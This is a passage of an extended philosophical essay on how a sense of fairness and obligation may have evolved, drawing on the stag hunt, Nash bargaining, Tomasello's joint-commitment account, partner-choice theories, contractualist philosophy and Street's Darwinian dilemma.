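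A joint commitment can make an agreement more credible by giving each player another reason to keep it. In the version where a hare is always worth 3, suppose that Adam would feel guilty if he agreed to hunt the stag and then left Eve waiting, and that the guilt would be as bad for him as losing 2 units of food. A hare is then worth only 1 to him if Eve has kept her word, but still 3 if she has deserted him too. With these payoffs, he does better to join her if he thinks the chance that she will turn up is above 1/2. If they both know that they are both prone to guilt, each also has more reason to expect the other to turn up. The size of the guilt is invented, but any amount lowers the trust they need. Fear of losing a partner would lower it in the same way, so the game can't show that a sense of obligation keeps Adam to his word.

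The stag hunt explains less about fairness, because it assumes equal shares. The whole stag is worth 8. If Adam took 4.9 and left Eve 3.1, she would still get slightly more than from a hare, and hunting together would still be an equilibrium. But she would have to be about 97% sure that Adam would join the hunt before she risked it, while he would need to be only 61% sure of her. Equal shares keep the more doubtful hunter's risk as low as possible, which gives even selfish hunters some reason to prefer them. They would prefer them because they want the hunt to go ahead, which has nothing to do with what Eve deserves. This preference for equal shares also depends on both hunters being equally good at catching hares. If Adam were better at it, he would want a larger share of the stag before he took the risk.

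### Leaving for a better offer

Adam and Eve could also hunt together every week and punish each other for behaving badly. Game theorists have proved a result about such repeated games called the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient and can watch each other, they can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them, including very unequal arrangements. Eve may go on for years accepting a tenth of the surplus from hunting together if her only alternative is none of it.

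Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, conclude that partner control can't explain fairness. Their argument concerns partners who respond to cheating by cheating, whereas Tomasello's early humans protest. But someone who protests appeals to a standard, and the folk theorem doesn't determine that standard. Baumard and colleagues think that partner choice does. People who offer others too little end up without partners, and people who offer too much get exploited. If two hunters put in the same work and have equally good opportunities elsewhere, neither should accept less than half. If the stronger hunter takes the whole carcass, the other will hunt with someone else next time.

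The same reasoning leads to unequal shares when people contribute unequally. If Adam puts in three times as much as Eve, he should receive three times her share, because otherwise he would do better by taking a role like hers in three different hunts. A talented hunter should also get more, because he has better alternatives.

This account works only if people have a real choice of partners. Baumard and colleagues cite an ethnographer's description of the Chenchu, a foraging people in India, among whom a man who has quarrelled with his group can move to another. He usually has only two or three groups to choose from, and if he is notorious, none may keep him for long, which gives him a strong incentive to behave well. But with so few alternatives, one person may easily have much better options than another, and the theory then predicts unequal shares.

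Partner choice could also have favoured people who care about fairness for its own sake, if others can recognise them. Baumard and colleagues compare Ann, who respects other people's interests because she thinks she should, with Bob, who does so only when it benefits him. Bob will cheat if he thinks nobody can find out, and he will sometimes be wrong, so people who can tell the two apart prefer Ann as a partner.

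There is some evidence that people can tell how generous others are. In one experiment, 122 secondary-school pupils played an anonymous game in which they decided how much to give away, then guessed what their classmates had decided. Their guesses were better than chance. People also judge motives from small signs. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought best of the administrator when he quickly chose to save the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he took a long time. These results suggest that being like Ann is an advantage today. They don't show that partner choice made people like her, but they make one step of that explanation more plausible.

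### The Nash bargaining solution

*Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer* (André, 2022) models this idea mathematically. People face a trade-off between what they can gain from someone now and how their behaviour will affect their reputation. In the paper's two-player model, those who handle this trade-off best maximise the generalised Nash product. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of the field (Le Pargneux, 2025), André and his colleagues apply this result to psychology. They think that the moral sense works out the best bargain for each interaction and makes people feel a duty to keep to it, even while they are tempted to cheat.

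To find the ordinary Nash bargaining solution, subtract what each person would get without a deal from what they would get with it, and multiply the two gains. The solution is the deal with the largest product. Suppose Adam and Eve can divide 10 units if they cooperate, while without a deal Adam would get 2 and Eve nothing. If Adam's share is x, the product is

(x − 2)(10 − x) = −x² + 12x − 20.

The product is largest where its slope, 12 − 2x, is zero, so x = 6. Adam gets 6 and Eve gets 4, which makes the product 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 3 × 5 = 15 for an even split. In effect, Adam first gets back the 2 units he could have had without the deal (his outside option), and the pair then split the other 8 equally. They would get 5 each only if their outside options were the same.

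In the generalised version, one person's gain can carry more weight than the other's. If Adam's gain had three times the weight of Eve's, he would get 8. A theory that left these weights open could fit any division, so theorists must specify in advance what determines them.

The ordinary solution fits Hamann and colleagues' experiment with marbles surprisingly well. When two children had to pull the board together, neither could get any marbles alone, so the solution is two each. When they worked in parallel, each could get her own marbles alone. One would have three and the other one with or without a deal, so the lucky child had no reason to give any up. This is roughly how three-year-olds shared, though they needn't have multiplied anything, since a simple rule of thumb could lead to the same result. The model also explains, without relying on a "we" or equal respect, why working equally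 hard made so little difference.

The bargaining model predicts equal sharing only if the lucky child thinks back to the situation before she pulled. Once the marbles have rolled, she has three and can walk off with them, and a new bargain at that point would let her keep them. In the last of the three studies, she also knew that no more marbles were coming. To share equally, she has to treat herself as bound by terms that nobody stated. The marble studies alone can't show whether she does this because of her commitment to her partner, as Tomasello argues, or because of a moral sense that evolved through partner choice, as Baumard and colleagues argue.

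Giving children unequal outside options might show whether they share equally because of bargaining or because they see each other as equals. Suppose two children must pull together to get six marbles from a board. If one refuses, she can get two marbles from another machine, while her partner gets none. The Nash bargaining solution would give her four marbles and her partner two. If partners share equally because they see each other as equals, they should take three each.

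To test adults, Le Pargneux and Cushman wrote 12 scenarios in which two people would both benefit if either of them did something unpleasant. For example, two colleagues share a cab and have to decide whose stop comes first. The researchers gave one person more bargaining power, through either a smaller stake in the deal or a better alternative to it. In five experiments, and on five measures of moral judgement, participants favoured the person with more power when judging who could properly ask the other to do the unpleasant part, or refuse to do it.

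This fits poorly with the idea that people see partners as equals who deserve the same. It fits better if they are trying to make both people's gains equal. When Adam gets 6 units and Eve gets 4, each is 4 units better off than without the deal, even though the split looks like a reward for Adam's power. Someone might likewise think that whoever gains more from sharing a cab should accept the longer ride. Equalizing gains would still be a kind of equal treatment, but not the equal division of spoils that Tomasello describes.

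### Choosing among stable arrangements

Binmore, an economist, also thinks that fairness involves bargaining, but he thinks people use it to pick one equilibrium when there are many. It doesn't matter whether people drive on the left or the right as long as they all do the same. The choice is harder if people want different things. In one of Binmore's games, a couple on honeymoon lose each other in New York and must each decide whether to go to a boxing match or the ballet. Both would rather be together than apart, but he prefers boxing and she prefers ballet. If the problem came up every day, they could take turns. Binmore thinks that people solve small problems like this all the time without noticing, as when they decide who goes through a door first. Human ancestors had no leaders to choose for them, so they evolved a sense of fairness.

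Binmore argues that people act as if they had bargained without knowing which of them they would turn out to be. The philosopher John Rawls invented this "original position" to judge whether a society is just, but Binmore thinks it describes a habit that people already had. He traces the habit to food sharing as a form of insurance. Two foragers who don't know which of them will come home hungry tomorrow would both agree to share. Vampire bats do something similar when they give blood to hungry roostmates that have helped them before. In Binmore's account, people later went from imagining their own bad luck to imagining being someone else.

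In Binmore's account, fairness began as insurance between foragers who looked for food separately, before humans hunted together. If he is right, fairness doesn't come from collaboration. But insurance should make people most willing to share when one has been lucky and the other unlucky, and three-year-olds shared windfall marbles less often than jointly earned ones. Binmore could say that children start to share windfalls only once they have learned the norms of their society. Even so, the experiments with young children fit Tomasello's account better than Binmore's.

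In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) says that people call a division fair when each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to a "social index", a number for how much the society thinks that person's claim is worth. Existing power affects the division through both the status quo and the index. If Adam and Eve have equal indices and start from 2 and 0, they get 6 and 4, as before. If Adam already has 6 without a deal and Eve still has nothing, they get 8 and 2. The same rule therefore carries Adam's earlier advantage into the new division.

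The indices can also change the result. Starting again from 2 and 0, if Eve's index were three times Adam's, she would gain 6 and he would gain 2, leaving him with 4 and her with 6. Binmore thinks that people pick up these indices by imitating those around them. Over time, he argues, the indices shift until the division people sincerely call fair is the same as the Nash solution, which is what the two would get by bargaining with whatever power they had.

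Binmore's predictions about status are hard to follow. In his lecture he says that people of high status will get a smaller share of a surplus, but his 2006 article mentions a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner who had better not take too much of the best dish. Le Pargneux's account of the theory offers a way to reconcile the two, because in it status lowers a person's index but raises what they would have without a deal. A rich relation could then gain less from the bargain than a poor one and still end up with more food.

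The economist Robert Sugden, replying to the lecture, objected that fairness needs no imaginary bargain. At a crossroads, he lets the driver who arrived first go first because he has learned that other drivers do the same. If someone pushes in, he thinks that is unfair because he was relying on the custom. The custom may have spread just because it is easy to learn. Binmore agreed that norms usually develop gradually, but he still thinks fairness norms are special in some way.

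Sugden's view can explain equal shares, as a simple rule that many people have learned, but it can explain unequal ones just as easily. O'Connor, in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, describes a game in which two people each demand part of a resource. If their demands come to no more than the whole, they get what they asked for. Otherwise they both do badly. Both asking for half is an equilibrium. But if people can tell two groups apart, another equilibrium is for members of one group to ask for 60% and members of the other for 40%. Anyone in the second group who asked for half would end up worse off. On Sugden's account, other people might even think his demand unfair. The game is the same whether he gives way because he accepts the custom or because he can't afford a fight.

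Binmore says that foragers mostly keep to their norms because others would punish them, first by laughing at them, then by ignoring them, and finally by throwing them out. He doubts that people have an inner mechanism that binds them to agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Binmore says that nearly everyone who plays it for money in a laboratory is cheating after about ten rounds. But Baumard and colleagues stress that most people respect others' interests in anonymous experiments even when it isn't to their advantage. Both can be right if people start by cooperating and stop when others cheat. Tomasello could add that players in the standard experiment can't talk, and so have made no commitment to each other.

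### Whether these models leave room for a "we"

A simple game called Hi–Lo shows what the models leave out. Adam and Eve get 10 each if they both choose High, 1 each if they both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. They should obviously both choose High. But if Adam asks only what is best for him given what Eve will do, he can't work out what to choose, because High is best if she chooses High and Low is best if she chooses Low. Eve has the same problem with him. If each of them asks "What should we do?", the answer is High, because they both get the most that way.

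Game theorists call this team reasoning. *Virtual bargaining* similarly proposes that players choose the equilibrium they would have agreed on if they could have communicated. In both theories, players consider what is best for the pair before deciding what to do themselves. This "we" involves much less than Tomasello's, since Adam might choose High by team reasoning without feeling any obligation to Eve.

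Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2016, and Tang, Gao and colleagues in their work on an "Imagined We", built computational models in which agents plan as a joint agent. In the stag hunt, such an agent would find the best pair of moves, as if one mind controlled both hunters, and then carry out its own half. It would also need to judge from Eve's movements whether she was doing her half, because hunting the stag alone brings nothing. Since its plan covers both hunters, it would have something like a role ideal for each. If Eve wandered off, it could detect that she had departed from the plan and make a new one, but joint planning alone would not make it think that she owed it an explanation.

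So these models don't make a "we" unnecessary, but they do explain its roles separately. Joint planning could get two hunters to the stag, and a sense of the best bargain could settle how they divide it. The bargaining account can also explain part of what makes an obligation directed. If Eve gets less than the bargain allows, she is the one with a complaint, and if she lets Adam off, she has accepted new terms. The account has more trouble explaining why an agreement matters when the payoffs stay the same. Winter and Tomasello's five-year-olds kept their agreement when nobody was watching, though children who had made no agreement faced the same costs and benefits. Le Pargneux lists what explicit agreements add to implicit ones among the open questions for researchers.

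### What adults think others would agree to

Psychologists have begun to test whether adults use imaginary bargains when they judge right and wrong. Most moral psychologists study whether people judge by rules or consequences, so these researchers design cases in which an agreement would lead to a different judgement from either. Le Pargneux reviews the experiments, including several of his own.

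In one series of studies, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues told participants that a stranger had offered someone money, for example $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. This would break the simple rule that only the owner may alter a house. Yet a substantial proportion of participants thought it acceptable to take the money if there was enough to compensate the neighbour. They thought it better to pay the neighbour than to give the money to charity or to someone else whose house had suffered in the same way, so they did not just want the money to do as much good as possible. They were also more willing to break the rule if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed.

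People may believe that anyone who damages property should pay the owner, so paying the neighbour isn't strong evidence for an imaginary bargain. The effect of the neighbour's character is better evidence, because the paint and the money are the same in both cases, but participants may have assumed that a reasonable neighbour would be less upset.

*Resource-rational contractualism* builds on the idea that people should settle for what they would have agreed to in an ideal bargain. Working that out takes effort, and Trujillo and colleagues tested whether people do it only when the stakes are high and otherwise follow a rule. They varied the stakes in the same story and fitted a model to each participant's answers. About a third of participants seemed to think in terms of a bargain throughout, and another third followed the rule throughout. The rest followed the rule when the stakes were low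 and thought in terms of a bargain when they were high. If that is right, a theory in which everyone's moral sense always works out the best bargain is too simple, unless the rule is itself a shortcut to that bargain.

Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun presented the choice in a real lottery. Players could destroy another player's ticket without permission, which released extra tickets, or leave it alone, as a rule about property would require. A player who destroyed the ticket could keep the extra tickets, split them with the ticket's owner, or give tickets of higher value to another player. Most participants judged splitting them with the owner to be morally best, even though giving tickets to the other player would have produced more value.

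The same researchers then designed a game that comes closer to a joint commitment. Two players could both earn money, though unequal amounts, if they coordinated on which of them would press a button. They couldn't talk, but they could let the colour on a die decide. Compared with when the die gave no guidance, outside observers judged a player's choice more appropriate if it followed the die and less appropriate if it went against it. This suggests that adults can treat an arrangement as binding when both sides can see it, even if nobody has agreed to it. But the observers may also have thought that a die is a fair way to decide, as children think of an unbiased wheel, and that a player who ignores it is taking more than their due.

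According to Le Pargneux, the experiments support the claim that people see which arrangement would suit everyone and act on it, but not the claim that they imagine a whole negotiation with offers and counter-offers. This makes it hard to say what the idea of a bargain adds to a preference for arrangements from which everyone gains, except when it matters who would have agreed.

These judgements also apply to people who have never acted together. The neighbour hasn't helped paint his house and doesn't know about it, but participants think the money should go to him. Tomasello could attribute this to a whole society's norms about property. It could equally mean that people can think about what someone would accept without first forming a "we" with him. That would be closer to Scanlon's question about which principles nobody could reasonably reject than to Gilbert's example of people walking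 together.

There are fewer direct tests of reasoning as a "we". Adults are good at coordinating without talking, and experiments on team reasoning suggest that they sometimes do it by asking what is best for the pair, but these experiments don't test obligation. For moral judgement, Le Pargneux relies mainly on experiments with children and says that researchers should test whether implicit joint commitments affect adults too. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's surveys partly test this, and found that people expected a departing companion to give notice but not to ask permission.

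### What if everybody did that?

People also judge an action by imagining that everyone did it, which psychologists call universalisation. Suppose the fish in a lake will die out only if more than five people use a powerful new hook. One person using it alone does no harm. But if 20 people would like to use it, someone who asks "What if everybody did that?" will think that even the first person should not.

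Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories about a fisherman using a hook that others at the lake might also want. Participants' judgements about the fisherman depended on how many others were interested in using the hook, whether enough use would make the fish population collapse, and how everyone at the lake would be affected if they all used it. Models based on rules, outcomes or existing norms couldn't explain all of these effects, but a model of universalisation reproduced the main pattern. Children aged four to eleven also took into account how many people wanted the hook.

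Awad and colleagues studied a more familiar case, jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. They asked participants whether jumping the queue for a given reason was acceptable and what its consequences would be, including what would happen if people were always allowed to do it for that reason. Their answers about always allowing it were the most closely related to disapproval. This is weaker evidence than the fishing stories, because someone who already disapproves of queue-jumping may predict worse results from it.

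Binmore rejects universalisation as a guide to rational choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but that gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. The fishing experiments don't contradict him, because they concern what people think is right, not what they would do themselves.

Participants' judgments about the fisherman challenge Tomasello more directly. The fisherman has no partner, has promised nothing, and may never have met the others who use the lake, yet participants hold him to a standard that would apply to anyone in his place. Tomasello thinks early humans came to see themselves as one among equals by exchanging roles in a hunt. Adults today can evidently take this view of people who merely use the same lake. They may have extended it from partners to everyone, as he supposes, or they may not have needed partners to acquire it.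 One way to find out would be to test whether people apply the standard more strictly to fishermen who manage a lake together than to strangers who happen to fish there.

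## What human values would consist in if the account is right

The fisherman may want the extra fish and still agree that he shouldn't use the new hook. People use the word "value" both for what someone wants and for the standard he accepts. If Tomasello is right about where obligation came from, a description of someone's values that covers only what he wants will leave out a large part of them.

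### Wanting three sweets and owing one

Suppose the child with three sweets would like to keep them all, but accepts that his partner has a claim to one. Economists usually describe a person's values as a ranking of outcomes. On this view, the child compares a three-to-one split with an even split and picks whichever he ranks higher.

His ranking needn't be selfish. In a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person who is ahead of someone else scores an outcome as his own share minus β times the gap between them, where β measures how much he dislikes being ahead. If the child has three sweets and she has one, he scores 3 − 2β. If they have two each, he scores 2. So he gives one away if β is more than 1/2.

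If β is 0.4, he keeps all three. But two children who keep them may rank the two outcomes the same way and still react differently when a partner complains. One may mumble an excuse, while the other has no idea what she is complaining about.

Suppose the partner tells the child he can keep all his sweets. A child who only dislikes unequal piles should still even them out, since they are as unequal as before, but a child who thought he owed her a sweet no longer owes it. Hamann and colleagues' study raises a similar difficulty, because three-year-olds who were ahead by the same number of marbles shared more often when they had pulled the board together. β would therefore have to depend on how the children got the marbles.

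An economist can deal with this by describing the outcomes in more detail. The child might rank keeping three sweets with his partner's consent above sharing them, and sharing them above keeping three against her protest. Almost any consistent behaviour fits some ranking if the descriptions are detailed enough. But the descriptions now include consent and protest, and the ranking doesn't explain why either should matter to him.

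A value can also be a standard that people hold one another to within a role or relationship, as fairness between partners would be. The lucky child holds this value even while he would rather eat all the sweets, because he accepts that his partner is entitled to object and would object himself in her place. To tell whether he holds it, we would need to see how he responds to her complaint as well as what he does with the sweets.

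People have other values too. Suppose a hungry child who did none of the pulling is watching. She has no claim on the sweets as a partner, but the lucky child may feel sorry for her. He may also be fond of his partner, or want to be generous whether or not anyone asks him to be. On a plural view, the standards people hold one another to are one kind of value, alongside sympathy, attachment and personal ideals. These can conflict. If he gives his spare sweet to the hungry child, he is being kind, but his partner can still complain.

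Tomasello's position is closest to the plural view. He describes obligation as a voice that judges a person's other motives, so those motives must already exist. If his account is right, it explains one kind of value but doesn't show that the other kinds are really obligations too.

### The same act in different relationships

The standards also vary with the relationship. In a commentary on Tomasello's article, Clark, Earp and Crockett describe a woman who could easily give a hungry boy a hot meal but doesn't. If she is his mother, she has probably failed in an obligation. If she owns a restaurant nearby and isn't related to him, she probably hasn't. Similarly, a man should pay a woman for a lift to the airport if she is his taxi driver, but not if she is his sister.

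Clark and colleagues distinguish relationships in which people keep track of each other's needs, as friends and families do, from those in which they keep track of what each has contributed. The rule "repay what you receive" suits a taxi ride but would be odd in a marriage. So a list of the rules a person values should specify which relationships each rule applies to. Tomasello welcomed their distinction as an elaboration of his theory.

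Relationships don't always settle what to do, either. In another commentary, Franks and Stewart imagine that Sam has stolen from Kim and Jo, fellow members of his Christian community. Kim wants to punish him and Jo wants to forgive him. Each can appeal to values the whole community shares, so asking what "we" expect doesn't settle which to choose. They have to decide how much punishment and forgiveness matter to them in this case. A personal ranking of values may describe that decision well, though not what Sam owes them.

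### What contractualists would say about the division

If the sense of obligation grew out of agreements, that may seem to support contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on agreement. But contractualists disagree about what kind of agreement matters. Le Pargneux distinguishes followers of Thomas Hobbes, who start with self-interested people seeking mutual advantage, from followers of Immanuel Kant, who start with people who respect one another as equals.

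The bargain between Adam and Eve shows how they differ. The two can divide 10 units of food if they cooperate, but without a deal Adam would get 2 and Eve nothing.

The philosopher David Gauthier belongs to the Hobbesian side. He argued that morality consists of limits on self-interest that rational people would accept for their own benefit. People who accept such limits do better over time than people who take every advantage, because others shut the latter out of profitable cooperation. To find the right bargain, he originally proposed comparing what each person gives up with the most that person could have hoped to gain. The best deal keeps the larger of these two concessions as small as possible. Adam could hope for all 10 units, a gain of 8 over what he has already. Eve could hope for 8, because Adam wouldn't accept less than 2. If Adam gets x, the concessions are

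(10 − x)/8 for Adam and (x − 2)/8 for Eve.

The larger concession is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when x is 6. Adam then gets 6 and Eve gets 4, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

Rawls asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or wealth. He thinks they would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is best. Someone who didn't know whether she would be Adam or Eve would then prefer 5 each to 6 and 4. But if giving Adam more led him to produce more, so that he ended up with 7 and Eve with 6, she would choose that over 5 each. Applying this test to a single hunt simplifies Rawls's view, because he designed it for the basic rules of a society and his principles also require equal liberties and equality of opportunity, though he thought his method could be extended to ethics generally.

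On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The theory doesn't specify exactly how much Adam and Eve should each get. If Adam's 2 units come from a lucky find, Eve can object to a principle that gives him more of what they produce together. If he is giving up a day's work on his own traps, her objection is weaker. Scanlon allows many grounds for objecting, including unfairness, loss of freedom and harm to someone's well-being. Anyone who uses his theory must judge which objections are reasonable.

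The evidence on origins partly supports Gauthier's theory and partly supports Scanlon's. Gauthier's fits the pressures that may have produced a sense of obligation, since hunters who took every advantage would have lost their partners. It also fits how adults favoured the person with better alternatives in Le Pargneux and Cushman's scenarios. But a child who accepts a complaint thinks it is justified, not just that he will gain by giving in, which makes him more like the people Scanlon describes. Tomasello also borrows Scanlon's phrase "what we owe to each other" for the feeling he wants to explain.

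Rawls's theory gets the least support, although partners who know they could swap roles are a little like people behind a veil of ignorance. Children who had worked in parallel mostly kept the larger share, whereas someone who didn't know which child she would be, and who chose as Rawls expects, would have preferred two marbles each.

None of this shows that agreement makes acts right or wrong. Tomasello's partners make actual agreements, even if only by a look, while these philosophers ask what people would agree to under conditions that may never occur. The philosopher Derek Parfit also argued that the best version of contractualism picks out the same principles as rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. If he is right, people guided by a sense of what everyone would accept could still be doing what rule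 consequentialists recommend.

### Those who cannot be partners

Tomasello allows that people may owe fairness to outsiders once they come to see all of humanity as their moral community. But he doesn't say when people ought to widen it this way.

Strangers may count sooner than he suggests. In a commentary on his article, Dunning, Fetchenhauer and Schlösser describe experiments in which people got $5 and could keep it or hand it to a stranger they would never meet. If they handed it over, the sum grew to $20, and the stranger could keep it all or return $10. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 40% to 50%, so handing over the $5 was worth $4 to $5 to them, no more than keeping it. Clear majorities handed it over anyway, though they would rarely have made the same bet on a lottery wheel. They said that trusting the stranger was something they should do more than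 something they wanted to do. Those who felt most guilty or anxious about showing distrust were the most likely to trust.

People can feel obliged to someone before they have done anything together. Tomasello treats this as trust among strangers who belong to the same group. He may be right, since participants probably pictured someone much like themselves. A version of the study with a stranger from a rival group would test this interpretation.

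Tomasello's question whether we would owe Martians an apology is a less helpful test, because his Martians are invaders and people may refuse to apologise even to human invaders. If a careless driver broke a peaceful Martian's leg, many people would think he owed her an apology. Tomasello asks the same question about animals, but a dog can't understand an apology, even if it is part of the family.

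A baby can't understand a demand either, but a babysitter who goes out for the evening and leaves a baby alone has surely wronged somebody. The parents can demand an explanation on the baby's behalf. This suggests that someone can be owed things without being able to make demands. Darwall also recognises obligations that aren't owed to any particular individual, and a duty not to be cruel to animals could be one. Everyone could then blame a man for kicking his dog, even if they disagreed about whether he owed it to the dog not to.

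People who will never be able to cooperate are a harder case. Marshall's commentary describes a child with brain damage so severe that she can't become anyone's partner, even as an adult. Her parents are still obliged to care for her. Marshall also reported that children of five and older, in five countries, think parents have special obligations. Tomasello answered that by this age children have learned what their culture expects of parents.

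This answer makes the child's protection depend on what other people happen to expect. On this account, members of a group without norms about severely disabled people would feel no obligation towards them. Her parents' attachment might keep her safe, but strangers would have only sympathy to motivate them to protect her, and some would feel very little. Gauthier's theory has a similar consequence because it requires mutual benefit, and he accepted that people who can't contribute fall outside morality of this kind. Scanlon's theory has more room for them, because he considers letting a trustee object on behalf of those who can't speak for themselves. But his reason for appointing a trustee can't be that the person might have been a good partner in cooperation.

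Future people can't cooperate with anyone alive today or threaten to leave, so partner choice doesn't protect them. But Tomasello's Erewhonians already count their dead ancestors as part of "we", and they could include their descendants in the same way. His phrase "anyone who would be one of us" can apply to people in any century. The Erewhonians would still favour their own descendants over everyone else's. Rawls's approach partly avoids this because people behind the veil of ignorance don't know which generation they belong to.

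Parfit noticed a further problem with the idea of owing something to a particular future person. A decision to use up a country's resources changes who meets whom and when they have children. Someone born a century later might not have existed if the country had been more careful, so she can't easily complain that the decision made her worse off. Most people would still think the decision was wrong, but if it was, the wrong is hard to explain as a broken obligation to her.

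### Helping and not harming

Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro accept that people expect little help from outsiders, but they argue that the duty not to harm extends much further. They point to the growing number of public apologies by leaders of majority groups for past injustices to minorities. Almost all of these are for harm the majority did rather than help it failed to give. Tomasello could say that the minorities are now part of a wider "we", but that would imply that the majority should also apologise for failing to help. In his reply, he treats the distinction between harming and failing to help as one of the complexities of modern cultures and doesn't explain it.

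Culture may not be the whole explanation. Anderson and colleagues cite a finding that children as young as 14 months have more trouble following instructions to do something than instructions not to do something. However, putting toys away takes longer than leaving one alone, so the youngest children may only be responding to the extra work.

Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that power has shaped the difference. The rich have much to lose from a strong duty to help the needy, but they gain from a strong duty not to harm, because even someone with guards can be killed. They also have much influence over newspapers, churches and governments, which affect what everyone else thinks. He isn't sure this story is true, and offers it mainly to show that Tomasello needs to say more about obligations between unequal people.

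A simpler explanation suits Tomasello's account better. A person can avoid hitting anyone but can feed only a few people, so people need some way of settling who should help whom, and roles and partnerships provide one. A restaurant owner can leave it to Peter's mother to feed Peter, but she can't refrain from hitting Peter on the owner's behalf. If this is right, duties to help depend on a "we" much more than duties not to harm do, and Tomasello's account explains duties to help better than it explains duties not to harm.

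### Ideals that nobody else demands

People can also feel bound by something that isn't a person. In an example from Kish Bar-On's commentary, Bob is rude to Charlie, and Alice may condemn Bob because she cares about proper behaviour, without thinking that he owed Charlie anything in particular. Kish Bar-On draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that people's lives are shaped by what they care about, whether that is a family tradition or the fight against climate change. Someone may knowingly break an obligation to a friend for an ideal, without believing that a stronger obligation required it.

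Tomasello replied that members of a culture share ideals as well as obligations to one another, and that this shared identity was his main point about groups. Kish Bar-On partly agrees, since she thinks Alice holds Bob to her standard because they belong to the same group. But people don't always share their ideals with a group, and, as Killen and Dahl objected, some ideals lead a person to oppose her own group.

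Imagine a woman who gives up meat in a village where everyone else eats it. She may feel obliged not to eat it even though she owes this to no one, and none of her neighbours would blame her for a lapse or could release her from the obligation. Gilbert recognises commitments that involve only one person. In her commentary, she says that someone who makes a personal decision and then fails to act on it has gone wrong, though not necessarily morally. But a person can cancel her own decision whenever she likes, and the woman may not feel free to cancel this one.

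Olbrich questions whether all moral necessity feels like pressure. A man who refuses to betray his wife may find that he is unable to do it, and learn something about his own character. He might feel pressure if he were tempted, but he isn't. Tomasello ties obligation to the threat of losing one's identity, but for Olbrich identity also has a positive side, since people do some things because of who they are.

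Tomasello accepted much of this. He wrote that people also aspire, often for religious reasons, to live up to standards higher than their group's, and he left the relation between aspirations and obligations to future research. He could still argue that people first learned to hold themselves to standards by answering to partners, and only later applied this ability to private ideals. Even if that explained how ideals became possible, the woman's refusal to eat meat would not be an agreement with anybody.

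### Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

If fair partners ate and unfair ones starved, a belief in equal shares would have spread whether or not anyone deserved an equal share. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) built on this kind of point to make a general argument against realists about value, who think there are truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, so realists have to explain how that influence relates to these independent truths.

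Realists about value can say that the evolutionary pressures on our values have no relation to the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, because people would have arrived at the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. Or realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that certain attitudes led people to behave in ways that helped them survive and have children. In Tomasello's history, for example, hunters who believed in equal shares kept their partners, and this explanation works equally well if the belief was false.

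Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Tomasello's history suggests one way such tracking could have arisen. If a fair division is simply one that all the partners could accept, hunters who were good at recognising fair divisions would have kept their partners because of that skill. But what partners can accept depends on their attitudes, so a realist who gives this explanation can no longer hold that moral facts are independent of our attitudes, which is the view Street attacks.

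Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies differently, by considering what follows if a single claim about value is true and what follows if it is false. Applied to equal shares, his reasoning would be roughly that if partners really do deserve equal shares, evolution has, for whatever reason, led people to a true belief. If they don't, people who think they do are mistaken, and realists should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge. This seems too quick, because a realist would still like to know which case he is in, and his conviction would be equally strong in both.

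A course handout from Harvard, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common objection. Evolution has also shaped people's judgements about what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if Street is right about reasons for action, reasons for belief seem to depend on our attitudes too. Many people find that absurd, because a fresh footprint seems to be a reason to think an antelope has passed, whatever anyone feels about it. Street must either accept this consequence or show that the two kinds of reason differ. One difference is that a hunter who misreads footprints goes hungry because the antelope isn't there, but he may eat well despite having false beliefs about what people deserve.

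I think Street's argument is strongest against people who treat their feeling of certainty about a norm as evidence for it. Tomasello's Erewhonians experience their norms as simply right, and his explanation of why they do would apply equally to a bad norm. But the argument doesn't give anyone a reason to stop valuing fairness. Street concludes that truths about value depend on people's attitudes, and thinks this allows us to accept that those attitudes have many causes unrelated to reasoning. The argument also applies to more than obligation, since sympathy and love for one's children have an evolutionary history too. Anyone who gave up fairness on these grounds would have to give them up as well.

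### Whether an origin can support one

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks the history of ethics can help people judge it. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as a kind of technology. Early humans cared about each other enough to live together, but not enough to avoid constant quarrels, and they invented rules to make up for this limited concern. On his view, a change in ethics is progress if it helps solve the problems ethics is meant to address.

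This gives people a way to criticise a rule without claiming to know independent moral truths. If giving the spearer two-thirds of the meat keeps breaking up hunting parties, it is a bad rule. But a rule can keep the peace without being fair, for example when it exploits a minority too weak or frightened to quarrel. Kitcher answers that people should settle such questions in a discussion that takes everyone's needs seriously, including those of people far away. That would protect the minority. However, the reason for including everyone can't come from the original function of ethics, because the first rules served small bands that had little reason to care about anyone else.

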